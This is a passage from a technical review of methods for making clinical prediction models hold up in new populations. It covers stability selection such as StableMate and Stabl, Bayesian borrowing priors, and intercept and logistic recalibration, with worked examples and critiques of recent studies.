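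The procedure also becomes impractical with many variables, since 30 predictors already form more than a billion sets. StableMate, Deng and colleagues' faster version, first searches for predictive sets and then looks for stable variables within them. It adds and removes randomly chosen groups of variables as long as this improves the set. In the case studies, it repeated the search 2,000 times, each time starting from variables the lasso had selected in a random half of the data. The final model is a weighted average over all the searches.

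In a simulation with three environments, StableMate correctly separated a cause of the outcome from one of its consequences. The cause had the same regression line in every environment, while the consequence had lines with the same slope but different intercepts. StableMate therefore labelled the consequence environment-specific. Such a variable can still rank people well within each environment, and correcting the average prediction in each one might be enough to make it useful. Discarding it could therefore reduce discrimination somewhat.

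### Colon cancer in eight cohorts

Deng and colleagues tested StableMate on eight colon cancer studies from seven countries, with 604 patients and 596 controls. The predictors were the amounts of 313 microbial species in stool samples. The researchers tested each method by leaving out one cohort at a time.

The StableMate model that used only stable species had a significantly higher average AUC than the lasso, logistic regression on all 313 species, and a StableMate model that used every predictive species, although the difference between the two StableMate models was small. A random forest, which isn't designed to find stable predictors, had a slightly higher average AUC than all of them, but its lead over the stable-only model wasn't statistically significant. With only eight cohorts, a modest difference would be hard to detect. In a second analysis, which used the microbes' biochemical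 pathways instead of the species, StableMate had the highest average AUC, but every method predicted less well than it had from the species.

The researchers also used StableMate to select 23 stable species and trained random forests on those alone. The average AUC was 0.818, higher than with all 313 species. This comparison is biased towards StableMate, because they selected the 23 species using all eight cohorts, including the one they then held out for testing. The lasso also selected 23 species, including 20 of StableMate's, and its list also gave a high AUC, so selecting for stability made little difference.

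One reason may be that these data contained few unstable predictors to remove. StableMate labelled no species as cohort-specific when the researchers pooled the cohorts, although analysing each cohort against the others did reveal some. For example, *Prevotella copri* predicted cancer in the Austrian cohort, but its relation to cancer was not stable across the other cohorts, possibly because of a low-fibre diet in Austria.

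The results only concern discrimination. The researchers who ran these studies chose how many patients and controls to include, so the data can't show whether the predicted risks would be accurate in an ordinary population.

### Fewer variables, similar accuracy

Hédou and colleagues tested Stabl in five clinical studies, where it reduced sets of 1,400 to 35,000 variables to between 4 and 34. In the extended data of the preprint, *Stabl*, they also compared the method with the elastic net, a relative of the lasso that tends to keep correlated variables together.

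| | Stabl | Elastic net |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-eclampsia: median number of variables | 11 | 3,220 |
| Pre-eclampsia: AUC | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Severe COVID-19: median number of variables | 7 | 31.5 |
| Severe COVID-19: AUC in the training cohort | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Severe COVID-19: AUC in a separate validation cohort | 0.75 | 0.77 |

The reduction in variables is impressive and would make a clinical test much cheaper. But the COVID-19 results don't show that the smaller model transfers better. Its AUC fell by 0.10 from the training cohort to the validation cohort, compared with 0.09 for the elastic net. Neither drop is estimated precisely, since the 95% interval for Stabl's AUC in the training cohort runs from 0.74 to 0.94. The difference between the two methods in the validation cohort could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28).

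Hédou and colleagues found the same pattern when they predicted the time until labour begins from proteins, metabolites and immune cells in pregnant women's blood. Stabl used fewer variables than the comparison methods and predicted about as well in both the training cohort and an independent validation cohort. Together, these studies suggest that Stabl can shorten a list of biomarkers with little loss of accuracy.

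A method can also be good at finding the right variables but poor at prediction. *Benchmarking Sparse Variable Selection Methods for Genomic Data Analyses* (Kollipara, Maiti and colleagues, 2026) compared thirteen methods on simulated data, mostly with 200 records and 1,000 variables, and found that none was best in every setting. In one setting with yes-or-no predictors, 100 of the variables mattered. The adaptive lasso, a version of the lasso, was best at identifying them, but its prediction error was at least seven times that of two methods that began by screening out most of the variables.

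The benchmark doesn't include stability selection. Its simulated test records came from the same distribution as the training records, so it provides no evidence about new populations. Kollipara and colleagues also gave a few methods the true number of relevant variables, which an analyst would not know in practice.

### Agreement across ancestries

*The impact of stability considerations on genetic fine-mapping* (Aw, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines whether variables that hold across populations are more likely to be causes. Fine-mapping tries to identify which of many correlated genetic variants affects a trait. The usual method first removes differences in the trait that are associated with ancestry, then selects the most probable variant. The stability method instead analyses groups of different ancestry separately and prefers the variant that appears in the most groups.

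In 2,400 simulated datasets based on real European and African genomes, the stability method's top-ranked variant was causal 63% of the time, compared with 64% for the usual method. The two methods chose the same variant in 72% of cases, and these shared choices were 2.5 times as likely to be causal as variants that only one method chose. The methods agreed more often when the genetic signal was strong, which could explain part of this advantage, but the shared choices were still more likely to be causal among datasets with similar signal strength.

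In real data on the activity of 22,720 genes, the methods chose the same variant for 56% of them. The variants they agreed on scored higher on 361 of 378 measures related to biological function. Stability across populations therefore seems most useful as a second check on a variant that another method has already found. Aw and colleagues did not test whether the stable variants predict traits better in a new population.

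### Causal predictors against all predictors

Nastl and Hardt tested that kind of claim in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024). They used 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they identified the covariates that influence the outcome, then compared models trained on those covariates with models trained on all available covariates.

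In every task, the models with all covariates were more accurate than the models with only causal covariates, in both the source and target populations. The causal-only models didn't even have a smaller shift gap. Machine-learning methods designed to exploit causal structure did no better than standard models trained on the causal covariates. These methods include invariance penalties for neural networks, which a later section covers.

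The running example shows how an unstable predictor can be worth keeping. Suppose a hospital differs from A only in how often it orders the blood test for people who do not go on to have the event. It has the same mix of people and the same risks, and it also orders the test for half of the people who do go on to have the event. At this hospital, a model trained on A with risk group alone has an average squared-error loss of 0.120. The table shows the loss of a model trained on A with both risk group and the test order.

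| Share of people without the event who are tested | Loss with the test order included |
|---|---|
| 10%, as in A | 0.102 |
| 22% | 0.120 |
| 50%, as in B | 0.162 |

If the hospital tested people without the event at twice A's rate, the model that includes the test order would still predict slightly better than the simpler model. At B's rate, it would predict much worse.

Nastl and Hardt's results suggest that shifts in ordinary tabular data are usually too small, or affect too few of the predictors, for dropping the non-causal ones to help. The result might be different with a more extreme shift. It also depends on their judgement of which covariates are causes, although they report that it held when they allowed for misclassified covariates. The data probably also lacked some real causes, in which case the models with only causal covariates would not have the protection against shift that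 the theory predicts. Knowing that a particular variable depends on local habits, as a test order does, gives a developer a better reason to leave it out than a general preference for causes does.

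## Bayesian borrowing from other cohorts

A hospital that wants a model for its own patients may have only a few dozen recorded outcomes, while another hospital has hundreds. Risk estimates from the local records are noisy, and the other hospital's records may give more precise estimates that are wrong for the local patients. Bayesian borrowing uses the other cohort as prior information, usually with reduced weight.

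A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each value of an unknown quantity is before the new data arrive. Combining the prior with the new data gives the posterior distribution. In borrowing, part of the prior comes from the source cohort, and the new data come from the target cohort.

### The power prior

The simplest method is the power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000:

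p(θ | source) ∝ L(θ | source)^a × p₀(θ)

Here θ is the event rate in the target, and L is the probability of the source outcomes if θ were the rate. The initial prior p₀ is the prior the analyst would use without source data. The power a lies between 0 and 1. Setting it to 0 means ignoring the source data, and setting it to 1 means pooling the two cohorts. In effect, each source patient counts as the fraction a of a target patient.

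Suppose a hospital has seen 8 events in 20 patients, and another hospital has seen 40 in 200. A uniform initial prior, under which every event rate is equally plausible, has the same effect as adding one event and one non-event. The posterior mean is then

(1 + 8 + 40a) / (2 + 20 + 200a)

| Power a | Source patients, after discounting | Posterior mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.22 to 0.62 |
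| 0.1 | 20 | 0.31 | 0.18 to 0.46 |
| 1 | 200 | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.28 |

Pooling gives the narrowest interval, but it excludes the 40% rate that the hospital observed. If the two hospitals' true rates differ, adding source patients narrows the interval around a wrong value.

### How much bias is worth accepting

Kimura and Tamano (2026), in *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, show that many borrowing methods amount to a weighted average of the source and target results. For the power prior, the source's share of the average is

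w = a n_S / (n_T + a n_S)

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target patients. The bias is w times the difference between the true rates. A power of 0.1 sounds cautious, but here it gives the source half of the average. If the true rates are 20% and 40%, the bias is 10 percentage points at this power and 18 points with full pooling.

Borrowing may still help, because an estimate from 20 local patients alone has a standard error of about 11 points. When both bias and chance error are counted, a power of 0.1 gives a more accurate estimate than ignoring the source as long as the target's true rate is less than about 19 points above the source's. Even full pooling is more accurate than ignoring the source up to a gap of about 11 points, though with 200 local patients that limit falls to about 4 points. A hospital with very few outcomes can therefore benefit from borrowing from a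 population quite different from its own.

Clinical trials have a stricter standard because regulators want to limit how often a useless treatment passes. Kimura and Tamano point out that the borrowing weight must be zero if this limit has to hold however different the populations are. They instead ask the analyst to set a maximum Wasserstein distance between the populations, which also limits the difference in event rates. Their method subtracts the worst possible bias from the estimated treatment effect and chooses the weight that maximizes the worst-case chance of detecting a real effect. If event rates could differ by at most 10 percentage points and the source share were one half, it would subtract 5 points. Someone building a prediction model has less need for such a guarantee and can accept some bias if borrowing reduces the typical error.

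### Learning the discount from the data

Few analysts know in advance how far two populations differ, so most methods use the data to help set how much to discount the source. *Statistical methods for extrapolation from one population to another* (Wang, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) reviews papers published up to June 2025 and identifies 218 methods. Of these, 164 are Bayesian methods that adjust the source's weight according to how well the two datasets agree.

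The normalised power prior treats *a* as unknown and gives it its own prior. It also divides by a constant that depends on *a*, because otherwise the source data alone would change the prior on *a*.

This method can be very slow to adjust a to the data. In the worked example, a uniform prior on a has a mean of 0.50. Observing 8 events in 20 target patients lowers that mean only to 0.42, and the estimated event rate is 0.26, closer to the estimate from full pooling than to the one from no borrowing. Observing 4 events in 20, which matches the source perfectly, raises the mean of a only to 0.53. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PPD-CPP* that vague priors on the power can discount the source too heavily even when the datasets agree. They calculate the power from how well the source data predict individual target outcomes.

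Hierarchical models assume exchangeability, meaning that the cohorts' true rates are draws from one common distribution. If the cohorts vary little, the model pulls each estimate strongly towards the common mean. The meta-analytic-predictive prior is such a model's prediction of a new cohort's rate, based only on the earlier cohorts. The commensurate prior centres the target's rate on the source's and estimates how closely the two agree.

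These methods are closer to the power prior than they look. Wang, Mercier and colleagues note that, with one source cohort, normally distributed data and a known standard deviation ν between cohorts, a hierarchical model is identical to a power prior with

a = 1 / (1 + 2ν²/s²)

where s is the standard error of the source estimate. In the worked example s is about 2.8 points. A power of 0.1 therefore corresponds roughly to a belief that the two hospitals' true rates differ with a standard deviation of 8.5 points, which a doctor can judge more easily than an exponent. But one source and one target contain almost no information about ν. De Jong and colleagues' warning about estimating variation from fewer than ten cohorts applies here too, so the analyst's prior on ν will largely determine the result.

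A robust mixture prior combines an informative prior from the source with a vague one. If the informative part starts with weight w₀, its weight after seeing the target data is

w = w₀ L_H / (w₀ L_H + (1 − w₀) L_V)

L_H and L_V are the probabilities of the target data under the informative and vague priors. With a uniform vague prior, every possible number of events in 20 patients has a probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. The informative prior gives 8 events a probability of 2.7%. A starting weight of 0.5 on the informative prior therefore falls to 0.36, and the estimate is 0.36 × 0.22 + 0.64 × 0.41 = 0.34.

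All of these priors discount the source cohort as a whole. The latent exchangeability prior instead assumes that only some source patients follow the same model as the target patients, and it estimates the probability that each one does. The worked example doesn't contain enough information for this. *From priors to performance* (Chen, Santos and colleagues, 2026) notes that a mixture of yes-or-no outcomes cannot be separated without added structure, so nothing in the 40 source events shows which of them are relevant. It also cites a simulation in which the method's gains vanished as the number of incompatible patients grew and the number of compatible ones stayed fixed.

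In *Bayesian Design and Analysis of Precision Trials with Partial Borrowing*, Golchi and Morita (2026) give each source patient a power based on how similar the patient's covariates are to those of the target patients. They suggest dropping the least similar patients until the total weight is no more than the number of target patients. These powers don't depend on outcomes so, like importance weights, they can't correct concept shift.

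### Why moderate conflict is the hardest to handle

Prior-data conflict is a disagreement between the prior and the new data. The table shows how the robust mixture prior handles different amounts of conflict when the source rate is 20%.

| Events in 20 target patients | Weight left on the source | Estimate with borrowing | Estimate without borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
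| 6 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

With 4 events the data agree with the source, and with 10 they conflict with it so clearly that the source hardly affects the estimate. The source moves the estimate most at 6 and 8 events. Six events in 20 is a rate of 30%, compared with 20% in the source, yet the weight on the source rises from 0.50 to 0.70. If the true rate were 20%, about one sample in five would have six or more events, so this result is weak evidence of a difference.

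More target data solve the problem. With 40 events in 100 target patients, the weight on the source would fall to about 1%, but a hospital with 100 patients also has much less need to borrow.

Adding more source data can let more useless treatments pass when the source population differs from the trial's. Pan (2026), in *Qualify-Then-Borrow*, simulated trials with 50 treated patients, 25 controls and a set of external controls, using a robust mixture prior with a starting weight of 0.5. The true response rate was 30% among the trial's controls. When it was 15% among the external controls, increasing their number from 50 to 250 lowered their average weight only from 0.50 to 0.45, while the prior based on them became much more precise. The share of useless treatments that passed rose from 6.6% to 10.0%, against a target of 2.5%, and only 89% of the 95% intervals contained the true treatment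 effect. With full pooling, 63% of useless treatments passed.

### Differences that adjustment can repair

Pan's main recommendation is to deal with known differences before using the data to determine the discount. If the source has the same kinds of patients in different proportions, the analyst should borrow separately within each kind. If the source has a known problem that can't be fixed, such as an outcome the hospital recorded wrongly, the analyst should leave that source out.

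In one scenario, 80% of the external controls had a prognostic characteristic, compared with only 50% of the trial population. Patients with the characteristic had the same response rate in both populations, as did patients without it. Borrowing separately for patients with and without the characteristic reduced the bias from 1.9 to 0.8 points with 250 external controls, but the typical error fell only from 8.3 to 8.1 points. With 25 external controls, borrowing separately didn't reduce the bias.

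Another scenario shows why outcome data can't replace this kind of checking. Two external sources both recorded a response rate of 37%. That was the true rate in one source, but in the other the true rate was 30% and staff had recorded a tenth of the non-responders as responders. The borrowing model had to treat the two sources identically because their recorded data had the same distribution.

When the external controls matched the trial's controls, borrowing reduced the mean squared error by 21% to 42%, depending on the number of external controls. These simulations show what each step does, but they don't test whether analysts would correctly judge which real sources are usable, because Pan decided in advance which sources were usable.

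Cohorts A and B differ in one way that adjustment can correct and another that it can't. Suppose a hospital has 50 patients from B, 20 at low risk and 30 at high risk, and borrows data from 1,000 people in A. It uses a separate robust mixture prior for each risk group, with a starting weight of 0.5. The typical errors below are averages over all possible samples of these sizes.

| | Risk in A | Risk in B | Typical error without borrowing (points) | Typical error with borrowing (points) |
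|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk group | 10% | 20% | 8.6 | 8.7 |
| High-risk group | 40% | 40% | 8.4 | 4.6 |

Borrowing within risk groups removes the effect of A's different mix of people and nearly halves the error for high-risk people. It doesn't reduce the error for low-risk people, whose risk differs from that of low-risk people in A. If 4 of the 20 low-risk patients have the event, which matches the true rate of 20%, the weight on A still rises to 0.66 and the estimate is 15%, compared with 23% without borrowing.

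### The choice of prior in a melanoma trial

Most of the evidence on borrowing concerns control groups and treatment effects in clinical trials. Wang, Mercier and colleagues included only methods for trials in phase II or later, and excluded methods for prediction. They found no method that was best in every setting. Most papers proposed a new method and compared it with only a few others, usually in simulations, and many concluded that it performed well without saying when to prefer it.

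Chen and colleagues instead analyzed the same patients under several priors. Their current trial tested high-dose interferon in 426 people with high-risk melanoma. An earlier trial of the same treatment, with 262 people, had found a larger benefit. The table shows the estimated gain in the probability of surviving two years without a relapse, under one of their two survival models.

| Prior | Estimated gain (points) | Probability of any benefit |
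|---|---|---|
| No borrowing | 5.3 | 87% |
| Hierarchical | 5.4 | 88% |
| Commensurate | 5.4 | 88% |
| Latent exchangeability | 6.8 | 94% |
| Power prior, a = 0.5 | 7.5 | 97% |
| Normalised power prior | 8.0 | 98% |
| Power prior within matched strata | 8.4 | 99% |

The method in the bottom row uses a membership model to group similar patients and discounts the earlier trial separately in each group. Its 95% interval excludes zero, whereas the interval without borrowing includes it, so the choice of prior could change an analyst's conclusion about interferon.

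The choice of which parameters to share can matter as much as the type of prior. Chen and colleagues found that their hierarchical and commensurate priors borrowed almost nothing, but they had set up the priors to share only the covariate effects. The baseline relapse rates, which largely determine the treatment effect in this analysis, came from the current trial alone, so the result is weak evidence about how the methods perform in general.

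Chen and colleagues also checked how well each model predicted outcomes for patients left out of the fitting. The best model for each treatment group used borrowing, with the matched power prior for interferon and the normalised power prior for the controls. This is some evidence that the older data helped prediction, although each model was selected from 112 combinations of prior, survival model and number of time intervals. They describe the selected analysis as exploratory.

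### A neural network trained to borrow

In *Amortized Data Borrowing with Exchangeability-Aware Neural Posterior Estimation*, Huang, Lee and He (2026) replace the hand-written prior with a neural network. They simulate many pairs of source and target datasets with different kinds of shift, and train the network to estimate the target quantity from summaries of both datasets. Once trained, the network analyses a new pair in about 8 milliseconds, compared with a few seconds for a commensurate prior.

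They tested it on simulated pairs with 200 source patients and 50 or 100 target patients. Outcome drift here means that every source outcome is higher by a fixed amount. The table gives the results for 100 target patients, where the true value was 1.

| Difference between source and target | Commensurate: typical error | Commensurate: intervals containing the truth | Network: typical error | Network: intervals containing the truth |
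|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 92% | 0.23 | 98% |
| Partial covariate shift | 0.12 | 94% | 0.25 | 98% |
| Strong covariate shift | 0.15 | 90% | 0.24 | 100% |
| Partial outcome drift | 0.87 | 0% | 0.21 | 100% |
| Strong outcome drift | 0.87 | 0% | 0.20 | 100% |
| Strong shift and strong drift | 0.26 | 54% | 0.18 | 98% |

The network was much better under outcome drift and worse without it. Huang and colleagues conclude that its main advantage is robustness when outcomes differ, but they leave out the obvious comparison with using the target patients alone. With no difference between the populations, the best conventional method had a typical error of 0.11 using up to 300 patients. The 100 target patients alone should therefore give an error of at most about 0.18, and the network did no better than that in any of the six settings.

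The conventional methods also look badly tuned. Their average error under drift reached 1.2 with 50 target patients, so the drift must have been at least that large, and an adaptive prior should easily detect such a difference. The labels "partial" and "strong" drift are doubtful too. A method that weights source patients only by their covariates had the same bias, 0.66, in both settings. Its weights don't depend on outcomes, so the drift seems to have been equally large in both.

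Huang and colleagues then applied the approach to people with mild cognitive impairment in two cohorts of an Alzheimer's study. Within about two years, 37.7% of the 337 people in the earlier cohort developed dementia, compared with 17.0% of the 376 in the later one. The network estimated the later cohort's log-odds of dementia as −1.60, close to the observed −1.58.

This result almost entirely reflects the prior. Huang and colleagues had trained the network on values spread evenly between −3 and 0, with a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.87. The network's posterior had a mean of −1.60 and a standard deviation of 0.86, so the data had almost no effect. Its 95% interval corresponds to a risk between about 4% and 53%, whereas a standard calculation from the 376 patients alone gives 13% to 21%.

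### Borrowing the coefficients of a prediction model

Huang and colleagues used the same Alzheimer's cohorts to predict dementia from age, education, a genetic marker, several cognitive scores and other covariates. They fitted one logistic regression to the later cohort, one to the earlier cohort and one to both together, then tested all three on held-out people from the later cohort, 16.8% of whom developed dementia.

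| Training data | AUC | Average predicted risk | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later cohort only | 0.918 | 18.3% | 0.084 |
| Earlier cohort only | 0.923 | 24.8% | 0.088 |
| Both, pooled | 0.923 | 21.8% | 0.083 |

The earlier cohort's model ranked people as well as the local model but overestimated their risk. This suggests borrowing the covariate effects more freely than the baseline risk. Wang, Mercier and colleagues similarly argue that in trials, borrowing a difference between treatments may be safer than borrowing absolute outcomes. A prediction model still needs the absolute risk, so at least that has to come from the local data.

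Huang and colleagues also simulated borrowing for a single regression coefficient, this time comparing it with an analysis of the target data alone. The network's typical error was between 0.06 and 0.08, compared with 0.13 to 0.16 for the target-only analysis. But the true coefficient was the same in both populations in every setting, so the simulations couldn't measure the harm from borrowing when the coefficients differ.

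Chen and colleagues used an earlier trial of 822 patients to inform the coefficients of a logistic regression in a current trial of 183. The model relates death or progression towards AIDS to age, race, treatment and CD4 count, a measure of immune function. Every borrowing prior gave narrower intervals than the current data alone. Compared with the normalised power prior, the robust mixture prior gave wider intervals and the latent exchangeability prior gave narrower ones. The true coefficients are unknown, so narrower intervals aren't evidence of more accurate estimates. The study did not compare how well the borrowing priors predicted outcomes in new patients.

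The analysis by Chen and colleagues shows how an analyst can borrow the choice of variables almost unnoticed. They used the earlier trial, at full weight, to set the prior probability of each combination of covariates. The combination of age, treatment and CD4 count had a prior probability of 54% and a posterior probability of 56%. The current data supported the models that included CD4 count about equally, and slightly favoured the one with CD4 count alone. In effect, the choice of variables came from the earlier trial, even though the prior on the coefficients could discount that trial.

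Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Variable Selection on Small Sample Trial Data*, make this kind of borrowing explicit and decide it separately for each variable:

1. Fit a model to the larger, external dataset and estimate the probability that each variable is related to the outcome.
2. If that probability exceeds 50%, centre the variable's prior in the small dataset on its external coefficient. Otherwise, use a vague prior.
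3. In both cases, keep a large chance that the coefficient is practically zero, so the local data can still reject the variable.
4. Fit the model to the small dataset, and keep the variables that do clearly better than they would if their link with the outcome were random.

In simulations, the method selected variables more efficiently than existing borrowing and Bayesian selection methods when the relations were linear. The researchers also applied it to a small trial of islet transplants for type 1 diabetes, borrowing from a related trial. They aimed to identify which variables matter, which is a different goal from predicting risk accurately in new patients.

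Stability selection has a similar aim but uses different evidence. Applied to A's records, it would keep the blood test order even though the order predicts nothing in B. Borrowing would also start from A's coefficient, but outcomes from B could override it. With 100 patients from B, the two cohorts' coefficients would typically differ by nearly five standard errors, a clear conflict. With 20 patients, they would differ by about two, so the borrowed coefficient might be kept.

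This example favours borrowing because it assumes that the hospital has outcomes from B, which stability selection on A doesn't use. Pan, Chen and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues did not include stability selection in their comparisons, so we can't tell from their results which approach predicts better in the same cohorts. A fair test would give both methods the same few target outcomes and compare discrimination and calibration in the remaining target patients.

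## Adapting an existing model with data from the new population

A hospital that adopts a published model often has the model's formula but not the data used to fit it. It can still correct the model's predictions with its own data. The simplest correction needs only the local event rate, while re-estimating every coefficient may take thousands of local outcomes.

### Correcting the average risk

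Prevalence correction multiplies the odds of every prediction by the ratio of the event odds in the two populations:

new odds = old odds × [π_T / (1 − π_T)] / [π_S / (1 − π_S)]

Here π_S and π_T are the event rates in the source and target. As shown earlier, this correction turns the model's predictions of 10% and 40% into about 22% and 62% in B, where the true risks are 20% and 40%. The corrected predictions average 46%, although the formula used a target event rate of 32%.

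Intercept recalibration avoids this mistake by taking account of the local patients' covariates:

logit(new risk) = δ + logit(old risk)

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The analyst chooses δ so that the average new prediction equals the observed event rate among local patients. In B, δ is 0.22, which multiplies the odds by 1.24 and gives predictions of about 12% and 45%. Their average is correct, but the prediction for each group is wrong. The ICI rises from 4 to 6.3 points, and low-risk people remain below the 15% treatment threshold used earlier.

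In *Paediatric Index of Mortality 3 in Sweden*, Engerström, Eksborg and colleagues report that recalibration removed the model's overestimate of deaths in Swedish intensive care, but the recalibrated model did less well for high-risk admissions. They suspect that errors in recording where patients went after discharge were partly responsible.

If B had kept A's risks and differed only in its mix of people, δ would be zero apart from chance, and the original predictions would still be correct. Prevalence correction would wrongly change them to 18% and 58%. Under pure label shift, both methods give the right predictions. A hospital that can run the model on its own patients therefore has little reason to use prevalence correction.

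Survival models have an equivalent update. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* keeps a Cox model's coefficients and replaces its baseline survival, the survival probability of a person whose linear predictor (the weighted sum of the covariates) is zero:

new survival probability = (new baseline survival)^exp(linear predictor)

### Correcting the spread of risks

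Logistic recalibration also estimates a slope, b:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(old risk)

A slope below 1 moves high and low predictions closer together, which is the usual remedy for an overfitted model. In B, a is −0.18 and b is 0.55, which gives new predictions of exactly 20% and 40%. The fit is exact because the model makes only two different predictions, and two parameters can match any two risks.

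When a model has more predictors, the slope multiplies all their coefficients by the same number. *External validation of models for predicting cumulative live birth* shows the effect on a model that predicts whether a couple will have a baby after one or more cycles of IVF. These are some of the model's coefficients.

| | Original | Intercept recalibration | Logistic recalibration | Model revision |
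|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −0.995 | −0.983 | −1.193 | −1.775 |
| Each year of infertility | −0.029 | −0.029 | −0.022 | −0.016 |
| Sperm injected into the egg | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.161 | −0.006 |
| Male infertility | −0.101 | −0.101 | −0.075 | 0.051 |

Logistic recalibration multiplies all coefficients by a common slope, which shrank each one by about a quarter. Revision estimates individual coefficients again, which allowed two changes that a common slope can't make. The coefficient for sperm injection moved close to zero, and the one for male infertility changed sign.

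Neither form of recalibration changes the order in which the model ranks people, unless the slope is negative, but both can change who falls above a fixed cut-off. *Multidimensional neuropsychological heterogeneity in obstructive sleep apnea* tested a model for depressive symptoms on 135 patients, 66% of whom had such symptoms. Intercept recalibration left the AUC at 0.81 and halved the Brier score. However, specificity at the old cut-off of 11.7% fell from 50% to zero, because every patient's predicted risk was now above it. Flagging everyone would be correct if 11.7% were a deliberate treatment threshold, but a cut-off chosen to suit the old scores would need replacing.

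### Recalibrating before the cause is known

In *Against reflexive recalibration*, Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) object to adjusting a model before finding out why its predictions are wrong. They imagine that Hospital B tests a cancer recurrence model from Hospital A, finds it miscalibrated and recalibrates it. The model was miscalibrated because the two hospitals' pathologists assess tumours differently. If Hospital A's way of assessing tumours is more common, most other hospitals would be better off with the original model than the recalibrated one. If Hospital B is about to adopt Hospital A's method, the original model will soon be better there too.

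Something similar may have happened with a tool for predicting delirium. *Retrospective external validation of the Mayo Delirium Prediction tool* found that the original version was well calibrated in Swiss inpatients, while recalibrated versions consistently underestimated the risk.

Knowing the cause of a shift can also help hospitals that have no data of their own. Swaminathan and colleagues cite a prostate cancer model from a screening trial that recorded every participant's family history. Ordinary clinics tend to record only striking family histories, so a history recorded there indicates a higher risk than one recorded in the trial. The same explanation applies to any clinic that records family history this way. Checking and recalibrating a model separately at every site would be impractical, since about 5,000 American hospitals have an intensive-care unit, many with fewer than five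 beds.

Cohort B supports this argument. If smoking explains the higher risk of B's low-risk group, as suggested earlier, a model that includes smoking would need no recalibration. Recalibrating the intercept would correct the average prediction, which would hide the problem from anyone who checked only that average.

The table compares B with the label-shifted version of A, in which the event rate rises to 30% and the true risks are 20% and 60%. In both cases the original predictions are too low on average. Each figure is the approximate typical error in predicted risk, in percentage points, assuming the local sample has the same mix of people as its population. Refitting means estimating each group's event rate from local patients alone.

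| Local patients | B: no update | B: intercept | B: refit | Label shift: no update | Label shift: intercept | Label shift: refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.3 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 13.2 | 6.1 | 8.9 |
| 200 | 6.3 | 7.3 | 4.5 | 13.2 | 3.1 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 6.3 | 6.6 | 2.0 | 13.2 | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Under label shift, intercept recalibration is the best option at every sample size. In B, it is worse than leaving the model unchanged at every sample size, and refitting is worthwhile only with more than about 100 patients. A hospital that knew only the low-risk group's risk had changed could re-estimate that group's rate alone, which would be worthwhile with as few as 20 low-risk patients.

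A hospital could distinguish the two situations by the slope, which is 0.55 in B and would be 1 under label shift. But the slope's standard error would be about 0.37 with 50 patients from B, which is too large to distinguish 0.55 from 1, and about 0.19 with 200. Outside knowledge of the cause therefore helps most when a hospital has little data.

### The case for simple updates

Defenders of simple updates can reply that investigating causes takes time and expertise, and that patients receive inaccurate risk estimates in the meantime. Swaminathan and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, and they don't oppose recalibration that follows an investigation. *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* adds that updating usually gives more stable predictions than building a new model because it estimates fewer parameters. Updating can also determine whether a model is usable. *External validation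 and comparison of clinical prediction models* tested two models of kidney injury after the cancer drug cisplatin in Japanese patients, and both offered a net benefit only after logistic recalibration.

The best evidence on how much local data each update needs comes from *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026). They used a 2015 American school survey to fit a score predicting whether a student reported a suicide attempt in the past year, with 14 predictors such as bullying, short sleep and alcohol use. They then applied the score to the 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023 surveys.

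The AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86, but the score overestimated the average risk in three of the four later surveys. In 2017, reported attempts were 83% of the number predicted. Ma and colleagues then updated the score with 250 to 4,000 student records, repeating each experiment 50 times and testing on students from separate sampling areas.

With 250 records, containing only about 19 to 27 attempts, refitting lowered the AUC by about 0.04 and worsened the Brier score. Intercept recalibration beat refitting on both measures in all 50 repetitions for every survey. With 1,000 records, the researchers counted how often each method's calibration was close to ideal, using a rule they set in advance.

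| Target survey | Intercept | Intercept and slope | Full refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

With 2,000 records, intercept recalibration met the rule in at least 92% of repetitions. In 2021, however, the old score met the rule without an update. Its intercept was off by 0.03, and recalibrating on 1,000 records typically left an error of 0.055, so a routine update made calibration slightly worse.

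Intercept recalibration suited these surveys because the old score's slope stayed between 0.99 and 1.01 throughout. Ma and colleagues estimate that changes in the students' characteristics raised the expected risk in every later survey, while changes in risk among similar students partly or wholly offset this in three of them. Updating the intercept worked well without requiring an explanation of these changes, but it would have worked less well if the risk had changed mainly in one group.

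Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, simulated that harder case, including one scenario in which the source and target differed in case mix, event rate and the effects of some predictors. The target sample was just large enough by a standard sample-size formula, and the source sample was three times as large. The ideal calibration slope is 1.

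| Method | Median slope | Range of 95% of simulations |
|---|---|---|
| New model from target data alone | 0.73 | 0.54 to 0.95 |
| Source model, intercept recalibration | 0.75 | 0.66 to 0.83 |
| Source model, logistic recalibration | 1.00 | 0.74 to 1.29 |
| Both samples, source weighted by similarity | 0.81 | 0.69 to 0.93 |

Intercept recalibration varied little between samples, but its predictions were consistently too extreme. Logistic recalibration was right on average but varied much more from one sample to the next. Elayan and colleagues prefer the weighting method, which they had developed earlier, because it performs fairly evenly when the kind of shift is unknown. Its calibration slope was still well below 1 in this scenario.

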